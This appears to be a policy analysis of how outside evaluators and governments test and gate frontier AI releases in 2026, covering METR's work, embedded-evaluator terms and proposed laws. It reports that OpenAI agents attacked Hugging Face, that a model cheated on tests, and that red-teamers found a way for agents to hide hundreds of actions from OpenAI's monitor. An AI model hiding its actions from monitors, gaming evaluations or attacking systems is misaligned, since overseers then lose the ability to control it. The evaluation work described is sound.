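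OpenAI reviewed METR's draft on the informal understanding that it would check only for confidential material, and METR says it changed neither its conclusions nor its tone. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight", though it strongly supported trying out such arrangements.

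METR published the summary on 26 June, according to its *Updates* list. Its summary for another model, Claude Opus 5.5, is dated 22 September, the day Anthropic launched that model. Anthropic could have used METR's results before the launch, but the summary was published too late for outsiders to use it to argue for a delay.

### How much time and access do evaluators get?

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) found in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside evaluators' testing time ranges from none before release to more than 20 business days. Apollo Research and the British government's AI Security Institute each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

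A short test is especially bad at finding rare behaviour. If a model does something dangerous in one of every 10,000 sessions, testers need about 30,000 sessions for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. More time also lets evaluators design tests for that model and repeat those that go wrong. Twenty business days, or four weeks, would have fitted into the six weeks between wide staff use of Claude Mythos Preview and its delivery to partners.

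Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access, each combining access to the model with information about it:

1. At AL1, evaluators can send the model prompts and read its output, but learn little about how the company built or tested it. This might suit a minor update or a low-risk model.
2. At AL2, they also see some of the model's internals, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words, and get substantial information from the company. This might suit a model that is much more capable than the last.
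3. At AL3, they can examine all of the model's internal workings, train it further and get comprehensive information. This might suit a model with a step change in ability, or a case in which the release decision depends on the results.

METR had no access to the internals of GPT-5.6 Sol, so its model access was at AL1, though it had more information than that level requires. Charnock and colleagues would probably want AL3 for a test used to decide whether to release a model.

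An evaluator with deeper access could leak trade secrets or misuse a model that lacks safeguards, and company staff must spend time supervising the visit. Charnock and colleagues think that companies can manage most of these problems with methods from other industries, such as temporary accounts and secure reading rooms. But METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys, which worked only for public models, and had later probed its systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. So companies have reason to worry about leaks even when they trust the evaluators.

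Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to indicate how far a reader can trust an audit's conclusion, which can't be judged from the auditors' access alone. At AAL-1, which they call the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mainly assess a particular system. At AAL-2, auditors see more non-public information, depend less on the company's statements and assess the company as a whole. They recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They think AAL-3 is not yet feasible, and neither is AAL-4, at which auditors could rule out serious deception by the company.

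They also want each finding to state its assumptions and to lapse when those assumptions no longer hold. A report on a model can become misleading within days if the company changes the model or the software around it.

### Evaluators inside the company

METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly and that OpenAI noticed. If a later model appeared to behave better, METR could not tell from a normal pre-release test whether the model had improved or had become better at avoiding detection. To find out, evaluators would need to study the company's training and monitoring systems, which is the main argument for embedding evaluators in the company.

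In September 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face, Dario Amodei promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic. He said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman promised that evaluators at OpenAI would have "employee-like access", according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

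Anthropic chose Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, as its first embedded evaluator, but the terms are not yet settled. In October it announced a deal with METR that comes closer to the promise. According to The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, METR's staff get office space, company hardware and internal tools, and Anthropic has told employees to share information with them. The exceptions include the models' architectures, or basic designs, because Anthropic thinks these have a high risk of leaking.

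OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. The terms below come from Zvi Mowshowitz's summary and the OpenAI and Apollo announcements he quotes.

| Assessor | Task and length | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Could models covertly work against OpenAI, and would it notice? Six people for four months | Selected models and training data, monitoring systems, some researchers | Two reports; OpenAI may ask to redact confidential information |
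| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far; a second study is under discussion | Versions of the model from that run, records of its behaviour and monitoring | OpenAI's usual right to redact presumably applies |
| Transluce | Are OpenAI's tests of alignment good enough? Six weeks, with a follow-up of about eight weeks planned for early 2027 | Selected models, the tests and their results, safety case documents, some researchers | No public results on models used only inside OpenAI |
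| Goodfire | Study the inner workings of models to monitor and debug training | Model internals | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers; some public findings |

None of the published terms gives an assessor a vote on a release or a right to suspend one. Transluce's follow-up comes closest, because OpenAI intends to tell Transluce how evaluation results inform release decisions. An outsider could then check whether bad results ever led to a delay.

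If Apollo started at once, its four months would end in mid-March 2027. Its final report would come too late to affect a model that OpenAI released in January, although OpenAI could act earlier on anything Apollo told it. Goodfire's arrangement looks most like ordinary contract work, but it may change a model soonest because Goodfire's findings can reach OpenAI's researchers during training.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected that the scopes were very narrow, that only two of the assessors seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo's staff may talk freely only to people OpenAI has approved. If anyone else contacts them, they must tell OpenAI before talking substantively with that person. They may publish something an employee told them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently.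 If OpenAI declines to confirm it, they may disclose that OpenAI declined.

OpenAI answered that nobody has yet set standards for embedded evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Sending a few specialists to answer defined questions is a sensible start, but it isn't employee-like access. Mowshowitz also points out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which might be what a board most wants to know.

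### METR at Anthropic

METR conducted an assessment at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, which both sides treat as separate from the embedded-evaluator pledge. METR examined whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, and how much of any acceleration came from using AI to build AI. If AI greatly speeds up its own development, dangerous abilities could appear with little warning, and evaluators would have less time to test each model.

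Anthropic gave METR data on training and computing power, test scores for unreleased models, and interviews with staff. On 5 November METR reported that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's plausible range as 1.3 to 3 times. On Anthropic's combined index of test scores, the speedup was 1.9 times, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8.

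METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the acceleration. It attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, but called that figure very uncertain. In informal polls, staff estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR gave these estimates little weight because people had answered quickly and an individual's speedup is not the same as the company's.

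Outsiders could not have reached METR's estimate of the acceleration in Anthropic's AI development from public models. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR's evidence included three unreleased models whose training had finished between July and October. METR's estimate was higher than the 1.7 times Anthropic had published, because it included newer models. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report and found that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration".

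Readers can't check most of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most useful. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the redactions included the analysis of what might slow progress down. METR could therefore publish its view that it had seen no significant bottleneck over the next 12 months, but not its reasons. It had little confidence in that view and had changed its mind several times.

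Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, acknowledged the problem in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). "We redacted a lot," he wrote, explaining that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies speed up too. The second is a real safety argument, but both are reasons to withhold the same facts, so a reader can't tell which one led to a particular redaction.

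METR could at least tell readers what evidence was missing from its report. A German translation of the report, in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, describes a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss. METR wrote that the public would have to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal.

### Hugging Face, an inquiry after the event

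In late July, according to The Decoder, METR called for AI companies to log incidents like the attack on Hugging Face and for independent researchers to investigate the worst ones, or at least review the company's investigation. METR then carried out a retrospective study of the attack. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, try to explain why OpenAI's agents behaved as they did.

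The investigators had planned two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They noticed gaps in the records, and OpenAI supplied a more complete set only on the last visit. If they had kept to the original plan, their evidence would have been much poorer. METR and Redwood praised the access they eventually got.

OpenAI announced its August safeguards and training pause eight days before METR published its report, so its publication can't have caused them, though the investigators may have told OpenAI some of their findings earlier. The attack also gave OpenAI an obvious reason to act.

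An overlapping project offers clearer evidence of evaluators' influence. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood each sent a researcher to attack the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents. They found several new weaknesses, including a way for agents to hide hundreds of actions. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI says it has fixed the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, although the evaluators had not verified this.

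In November METR proposed a broad survey of misbehaviour at OpenAI that would have included internal incidents like the one at Hugging Face. OpenAI agreed only to a study of one training run, so METR's inquiry did not give it a right to investigate future incidents.

### Who edits the report?

Reuters' sources said that as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking strict control over what embedded evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, conclusions and publications, but it reserved the right to approve reports by new ones. Faculty, Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, will have less freedom than METR if Anthropic counts it as new. OpenAI said it was seeking only the redaction of confidential information, not approval over the full text of reports.

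METR's terms have varied widely, even within one year. They include those for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a study of risks across several companies.

| METR's work in 2026 | What the company could do | What METR could tell readers |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report, May | Redact its own information or leave the study silently, but not veto the report | Some of the redactions |
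| GPT-5.6 Sol, June | Approve the text | That OpenAI had to approve it |
| Hugging Face, August | Redact non-public information | Whether redactions removed anything important |
| OpenAI's monitoring system, October | Redact sensitive information; keep the full 61-page report private | Only a broad summary, without independently disclosing redactions |
| Acceleration at Anthropic, November | Redact any non-public information | Which important evidence was missing |

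A company's right to withdraw from an evaluation without public notice may matter more than any redaction. If companies can withdraw when the findings look bad, the published report covers only those that stayed, and readers don't know which ones withdrew.

These terms have not stopped METR from publishing criticism. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research. METR concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support this claim. But Anthropic had released the model in February, so the published criticism came too late to affect that decision.

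An evaluator may also soften a report without redacting anything. METR and Redwood changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of the Hugging Face report after OpenAI commented on it. They stood by their findings and said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed. But they acknowledged that their worry about deterring companies from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents had affected how they drafted, edited and redacted the report. No contract can rule out this pressure while companies are free not to invite evaluators back.

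### Who pays and who chooses?

METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its assessments. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. It does accept free access to models, which it uses for evaluations, research and engineering, and METR's *Featured Research* lists Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI among the companies that provide it. METR therefore does not depend on clients' fees, but it could still lose access. Rumman Chowdhury, a former American science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

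Commercial evaluators can grow without donors, which matters if every major release needs several evaluators. But they have more to lose than donor-funded evaluators if they offend a client. Accenture sells consulting to large companies, and Mowshowitz mentions a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly refused because it thought it could do more good if it didn't sell, which counts in its favour.

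Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose their financial ties and to wait before moving between audit and industry jobs. They also want standard contracts, to stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor, and urgent work on payment arrangements that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit.

For now, the companies choose their evaluators. They have a fair argument for this, because few people can do the work and a careless evaluator could take secrets to a rival. According to Reuters, the measures under discussion in October included having company employees watch embedded teams and barring an evaluator from working at two companies at once. METR has since signed with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so any such bar presumably applies to individuals. The bar would reduce leaks, but it would also make evaluators less able to notice that one company's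 safeguards were much weaker than another's.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Embedded evaluators depend on employees to tell them where to look. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, on 1 October, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's Hugging Face inquiry. In statements quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that the company had told him he was being fired for how he communicated with METR, but had not said what he had done wrong or put anything in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. Balesni said OpenAI had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. Wang warned that employees would now be afraid to raise concerns or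 work closely with such groups.

OpenAI gave a different account in a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*. Its research leaders said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, denied that the dismissals were about raising safety concerns, and said many of their researchers worked productively with outside safety organisations. The Wall Street Journal reports that OpenAI suspected the three researchers of leaking model designs to an outside safety researcher, and that its security officers found some of the three had used disappearing messages. All three dispute the company's account.

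Neither side has published evidence that settles the matter. A company must be able to dismiss someone who leaks its designs, and disappearing messages make it harder to show that a conversation was proper. But an employee who doesn't know what the three did wrong can't know what is safe to tell an evaluator, and may decide to say as little as possible. OpenAI could reduce this effect by publishing what its staff may tell evaluators, without discussing the individuals. Anthropic's instruction to share everything outside certain named categories is closer to what is needed.

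### Has an outside finding changed a release?

The public record contains no clear case in which a company delayed or cancelled a release because of an independent evaluator's finding. Not For Private Gain mentions two delays that OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee requested, but those requests came from OpenAI's own directors.

Anthropic's postponement of its next training run is the most interesting possible example of outside evaluators changing a company's plans. METR was working inside Anthropic when the company told investors about the delay, and may well have influenced the decision. But Anthropic did not attribute the delay to METR, and it delayed training rather than a release. Four days after METR's report appeared, Anthropic released updated versions of Fable and Mythos.

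That report could still affect later decisions through Anthropic's own rules. Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom Mowshowitz quotes, thinks the company has already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy. McCandlish promised an analysis of where Anthropic stands against the policy. Anthropic decides whether it has crossed the threshold, but if it decides it hasn't, it would now have to disagree in public with an evaluator that has seen its data.

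Outsiders have had more success changing safeguards and tests, as with OpenAI's monitoring system. METR also recommended changes to the safety experiments on gpt-oss, an OpenAI model, and later published its advice and described how OpenAI followed up. Companies have good reason to accept such findings, because a repair is usually cheaper than a delay and makes the next release easier to defend.

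A company might also have quietly postponed a launch after an unfavorable draft report, and a confidentiality agreement could prevent the evaluator from saying so. To find such cases, an evaluator would need to know the planned release date before testing began and be free to publish it afterwards, along with the date the company first saw the findings.

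## Can governments make evaluation a condition of release?

Unlike METR, a government can order a company to stop. No American law requires a frontier model to pass a test before release. In June 2026, however, the US government got one model withdrawn with an order and another held back with a request.

### The order against Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 worldwide on 9 June. Researchers at Amazon, which sells access to Claude through its cloud service, then used the model to get information on how to carry out a cyberattack, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026), a memo for the American think tank Third Way, notes that the officials who heard about this had played no part in earlier safety evaluations.

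On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the less restricted version of the same model. The department used its export control powers, which also cover foreigners inside the United States, so the order applied even to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's guide for clients, calls this the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model on national security grounds. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone the same day rather than try to sort its customers by nationality.

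Anthropic objected that the weakness was narrow and that other models, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, could find the same vulnerability. It also said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position. After two weeks of talks, the department let selected organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. By then Anthropic had added safeguards that block some cybersecurity requests and pass them to Opus 4.8. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, and some users soon complained that it now refused to answer basic biology questions.

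The order worked like a product recall, since it was binding but came three days after release.

The order wasn't based on an evaluator's verdict either. Sexton points out that the government had not found Fable 5 to be riskier than other models, and that it never explained why it lifted the controls. He also asks whether officials wanted to punish Anthropic. In February the Pentagon had labelled the company a "supply-chain risk" after Anthropic refused to supply a model without safeguards against use in mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. There is no public proof that this dispute influenced the order, but the government can't easily dispel the suspicion without publishing its reasons.

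### The request to OpenAI

On 26 June OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 but gave it only to a small group of partners, roughly 20 according to Quartz. OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that the government had asked for this, and that such a process should not become the long-term default because it keeps the best tools from users, including people who defend computer networks. OpenAI proposed names and the government gave feedback, according to Roytburg and Nolan's *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (2026).

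The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a small office in the Commerce Department, then tested the model further. OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer its questions. Sam Altman said that the commerce secretary, the treasury secretary and the national cyber director were also involved, and described a "collaborative back and forth" in which federal reviewers raised concerns for OpenAI to resolve.

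In July Axios' *Scoop* reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch. A White House official disputed this, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide the timing and scope of releases.

On the law, the White House was right. President Trump had signed an executive order on 2 June that told agencies to design a voluntary framework for testing. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* sets out the main terms:

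- The head of the National Security Agency decides which models are advanced enough in hacking to count as "covered frontier models", using a classified set of tests.
- A developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before it goes to other trusted partners.
- Nothing in the framework authorises mandatory licensing or clearance before release.

The 30 days come before the limited-access stage, so the government would see a model earlier than if they were counted back from the public release. But the order gave the agencies until 1 August to write the framework, so OpenAI had no agreed process to follow in June. Officials also had a larger role than the order describes, because they influenced which customers could use the model.

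### Who held GPT-5.6 back?

The Commerce Department's centre and METR both assessed GPT-5.6, but neither had the power to delay its release on its own. The centre's findings are not public, so no outsider can tell whether they changed anything. They may have helped to end the delay, if officials needed evidence before they would stop objecting to a wide release.

The officials' request clearly caused the delay, since OpenAI said it would have preferred a broad launch. OpenAI could legally have refused, but two weeks earlier the Commerce Department had shown with Fable 5 that it could take a model off the market in an afternoon. OpenAI wrote that the limited preview was the "strongest path to broader availability", which suggests it expected a refusal to make things worse.

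The threat could have worked even if OpenAI thought the government was unlikely to carry it out. Suppose, for illustration, that an export order would harm OpenAI ten times as much as a few weeks' delay. OpenAI would then do better to wait if it thought refusing carried more than a 10% chance of an order. A request backed by such a threat can constrain a company nearly as well as a veto.

OpenAI had other reasons to cooperate, though. Altman confirmed that it was discussing a possible government shareholding, and it may have shared some of the officials' concerns about hacking. The threat of an export order is the most plausible explanation for its agreement, but nobody has shown that an official ever made such a threat.

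Critics see a licensing system without the usual protections. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab told Fortune that the government was turning existing powers into "a backdoor licensing regime". Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to Trump, complained that the arrangement had no consistent rules. OpenAI had no published criteria to meet and no formal refusal to challenge, whereas a company refused a drug licence can read the criteria and appeal.

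### How independent are the government's testers?

The American testing centre falls short of the Evaluation Cooperation Group's standard for independence. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) reports that by November the government had renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. One director had been hired and fired within days in April, the next had resigned after a few months, and the head of the centre's parent institute was filling in.

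Two former officials told the Associated Press that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some people welcome this because access to the president could bring more attention and money. Critics worry that the White House could alter or mute findings that the industry dislikes. Both could happen, but interference with findings matters more for evaluation. The centre has already stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular models perform, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

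The Associated Press puts the centre's annual budget at $10 million, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, while Sexton puts it at $15 million. By either estimate, METR raised more from donors in six months of 2026 than the US government spends on its own testers in several years.

The voluntary framework is also hard to judge from outside. CBS News reported that the White House finalised it in August but had not published it by 10 September. There is a good case for keeping the tests secret, because a published hacking test could help attackers, and developers could train their models to pass it. This doesn't justify hiding the procedure, because outsiders who don't know how long a review should last or who makes the decision can't tell whether a company or an official has cut it short.

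Britain's AI Security Institute is better funded, but it depends on American companies for access. On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cites a Politico report that the White House had asked both companies not to share the models with the institute until American authorities had tested them. A senior US official told Politico that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. Anthropic had now declined twice that month to submit a model to the institute.

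The institute might still test these models later, but any results would come after release. Its reputation and budget did not get it earlier access, because British law gives it no right to see a model and another government could ask the companies to wait.

New York has set up its own programme at Binghamton University, with more than 80 scientists and access to the state's computing centre. Its researchers also can study only what companies disclose, according to Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models*. They may produce good research on released models, but they can't advise on a deployment decision they don't yet know about.

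### What the law requires before release

Several governments have or are considering rules for frontier models. Most of these rules require a company to produce a written document before release, but few let anyone stop the release based on its contents.

| Rule | What must happen before release | Who can stop a model | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | The developer assesses and reduces severe risks; signatories of the code send a report to the EU's AI Office | The European Commission can require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it | In force; the code is voluntary |
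| California's SB 53 | The developer publishes a safety framework and a report on the model | Nobody, but the state can seek fines | In force |
| China's generative AI rules | A security assessment and a filing with the authorities, for many public services | The internet regulator | In force since August 2023 |
| White House accord | Nothing that the law can enforce | Nobody | Signed in September 2026 |
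| FRONTIER Act | Risk assessments and independent audits, but no judgement on the release | The US commerce secretary, by emergency order | Not passed; its Democratic co-author is rewriting it |
| AI Kill Switch Act | The developer keeps the ability to shut its system down | The US Homeland Security Department, after an incident | In committee |

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of models with "systemic risk", who must test the models and reduce the risks. It presumes that a model is in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. Signatories of the code of practice also promise to send the AI Office a report before they put the model on the EU market, and normally to bring in independent evaluators. The AI Office does not have to approve the report. As with reports from the Pentagon's weapons tester, the report is required, but an unfavorable one does not automatically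 block release.

The Commission can also evaluate a model itself and, if it finds a serious risk, require the developer to withdraw it. The Act set August 2026 as the start date for these powers. They are stronger than any in American laws written for AI, but the Commission would mostly use them after release.

China's rules come closest to making evaluation a condition of release. A company must complete a security assessment and file with the authorities before it offers the public a chatbot capable of influencing opinion. However, much of the assessment concerns banned political and social content, and the rules do not cover models that a company uses only internally. Even a strict mandatory assessment can therefore miss the risks that most worry Western evaluators, such as a model escaping during training.

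California's penalties make it more expensive for a developer to ignore an internal evaluator that has a role in its published framework, but the developer decides what the framework contains. New York's RAISE Act requires large developers to register by 1 January 2027 and, from then on, to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours.

The White House accord goes further than these state laws, but none of its terms are enforceable. Trump and six technology companies signed it on 29 September. The Associated Press reported at the time that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and noted in November that the administration had not said how it would monitor the companies. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei welcomed the accord but argued that a single company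 that broke its promises could endanger the public.

### Two bills in Congress

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. It would apply to developers that train models using more than 10²⁶ calculations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Its requirements would increase with the size of the developer. They include risk-management frameworks, incident reports and independent audits, as Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) explains.

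The government would license private auditors called Independent Verification Organizations. Sexton describes what would happen if one of them found a catastrophic risk:

1. If the auditor judged the risk imminent, it would have to tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours.
2. The secretary could then issue an emergency order to suspend or restrict the model, even while the company was still developing it.

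This would give outside evaluators a formal route to someone who can stop a release, which none of the four organisations working inside OpenAI has. But Sexton points out that neither the auditor nor the government would have to decide whether to block a model before it reached the public. If an auditor was unsure, or found a risk that was serious but not imminent, the release would go ahead.

The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced the same day, would work mainly after something had gone wrong. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), companies would report incidents to the Homeland Security Department within 15 days, and the department could order them to slow or shut down a system. A company that defied an emergency order could pay $20 million a day. The bill covers only systems offered to outsiders and excludes incidents during structured testing.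 It probably would not have covered the attack on Hugging Face, which the sponsors had heard about two days earlier, because that attack began during a test and involved an unreleased model.

### Proposals for a mandatory gate

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes "release gate regulation", under which a regulator would decide whether to authorise a risky model after independent tests. If the results were not good enough, the regulator could ask for more tests, stronger safeguards or further training. Belfield also suggests that regulators might eventually approve the largest training runs before they begin. Regulators could identify those runs by the computing power involved, because a model's abilities often become clear only after training or even deployment. Governments could deny advanced chips to companies that refused to cooperate.

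By June 2026 Anthropic was asking for something similar. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) quotes its CEO, Dario Amodei, as saying that governments should block or reverse the release of models that fail to meet high safety standards. OpenAI had published its own proposal eight days earlier, but the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that OpenAI's proposed evaluator could not block deployment. The two companies therefore agreed that frontier models should be tested independently, but disagreed about what should happen after a bad result.

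Third Way proposes that an independent body decide before each launch whether the model is safe to release. A model that failed could not go on sale. Sexton would accept either the government's testing centre or licensed private auditors in this role. He wants every decision to block a model to have a time limit, and would let people who defend critical infrastructure use new models first. He would also raise the centre's budget to at least $100 million a year.

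Amodei went further in the 30 November essay where he described his own company's delays, outlining five principles for a law. The details below come from InfoCom unless another source is named.

- **Risk assessment.** Companies would assess the risks of training a model and using it internally, as well as of releasing it.
- **Testing.** Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models. The government could block those it judged unsafe, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*.
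- **Embedded evaluators.** Outside assessors would have access similar to that of employees.
- **A speed limit.** A company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable model to help build its successors. A qualified agency could extend the wait, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).
- **Pacing.** If a model's capabilities passed certain limits without a matching improvement in safeguards, the government could block further training or deployment.

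Companies would remain liable in court for harm even if they had followed the rules, so they could not hide behind a government pass.

The speed limit differs most from the other proposals. It would place a gate before one kind of internal deployment, the use of a model for research on more powerful ones. Third Way's gate would come just before release, too late to prevent problems like those Anthropic found when its own staff used Claude Mythos Preview.

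### Could officials abuse the power to block?

The Fable 5 case gives opponents of a mandatory gate their best argument. Officials may have treated Anthropic more harshly because of a quarrel, and a permanent power to block releases could tempt them to do it again. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, complains that Amodei writes at length about controlling AI without discussing how to control the officials who would have this power, according to Freedom Bunker, a site hostile to Amodei's plan. The complaint is partly unfair, because Anthropic's June proposal, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, warns against overly broad regulatory power, but that warning would not by itself stop officials from misusing it.

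Sexton replies that the government already has a standing veto through its export powers. If he is right, the alternative to a legal gate is the improvised one the administration used in June, which had no public criteria. A law could require written reasons, set a deadline for each decision and let companies appeal. A court could then examine those reasons if officials singled out a company they disliked.

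This is a good reply, but it depends on officials using the new procedure instead of the old powers. A president who wanted to act quickly could still issue an export order, so Congress would need to specify when such orders may be used against a model that has passed review.

Sexton's other option, private auditors, would make the tests somewhat more independent of the White House, but the auditors' weakness would be that the companies they judged paid them. According to Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, Utah legislators are considering how to stop companies from choosing lenient auditors. Having a public body assign the auditor and collect the fee would remove most of the problem, but that body would itself need protection from political pressure.

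### Are the tests good enough?

A release requirement can only be as good as the tests it relies on. In *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, Taylor (2026) argues that AI capabilities are growing quickly but the capacity to check them is not. He founded the American testing centre and now runs an AI company, so he knows the problem well but may also have a commercial interest in it. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher quoted by the Associated Press, gives the example of earlier tests that checked whether an AI agent had booked the right flight. Unless the tester reads every step, a serious mistake along the way could go unnoticed.

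METR had a similar problem with GPT-5.6 Sol, because its estimate of the model's time horizon depended heavily on how it counted cheating. A regulator that had to grant or refuse a licence based on such an estimate would be close to guessing. Worse, the public might treat a pass as proof that the model is safe.

The best reply is that a regulator does not need to measure a model's ability precisely to notice that the model helped testers plan an attack or broke out of its test environment. For risks that nobody can yet measure, the law could require the developer to argue that the model is safe and let the regulator reject a poor argument. Sexton adds that a pass is an assessment, not a scientific fact, so testing should continue after release. The FDA does something like this when it gives a drug provisional approval.

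None of this helps if the regulator lacks staff who can tell a good argument from a bad one. The Institute for Security and Technology made this point about OpenAI's proposal in June, writing that most of what would make the system work had yet to be built. It seems sensible to fund testers before giving them a veto, or at least to do both at once.

### Would a gate protect the largest companies?

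Le Pogam also argues that only rich companies could afford the lawyers, so the rules would shut out their rivals. *Fable's Return and Fallout* raises a similar worry, that officials might come to approve models from only a few firms. The companies calling for regulation, including Anthropic, stand to gain if it keeps newcomers out.

The proposed thresholds address much of this concern. Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic's June proposal would cover a model only if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations and its developer either earned over $500 million from AI or spent over $1 billion on AI research and development. A start-up like Le Pogam's would almost certainly be exempt. Belfield adds that a company able to pay for a frontier training run can easily pay for a review of it.

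If smaller companies are exempt, however, a laboratory that spent $900 million on research and earned little would escape the rules no matter how dangerous its model was. As training becomes cheaper, more companies could fit that description. A threshold based on what a model can do would be safer, but someone would have to test the small companies' models to find out whether the rules applied.

### What would a gate delay?

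A review would also hold up useful models. Sexton, who supports one, admits that agencies such as the FDA can take years, while AI companies release new models every few months. OpenAI complained that the wait for GPT-5.6 kept the model from people who could have used it to repair security flaws. A deadline would limit the delay, but evidence from drug approvals suggests that deadlines may lead reviewers to miss problems.

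Amodei's speed limit, a wait of 60 to 90 days, would take up 55% to 82% of the time between major models if they appear about every 110 days, as an estimate cited by Gomez and colleagues suggests. Customers could still use the model during the wait, so the limit would burden a developer much less than delaying a release for as long. But the waits could add up if each generation helps to build the next.

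Trump has argued that strict rules would let China catch up. Amodei himself thinks that American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so one 90-day wait could use up a quarter to a half of that lead. He wants to protect the lead by blocking exports of chips and chip-making equipment to China and cutting off remote access to data centres. His plan therefore depends on a second policy that the government has often failed to enforce. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that in November the Commerce Department was still closing a loophole that let Chinese developers rent restricted chips abroad.

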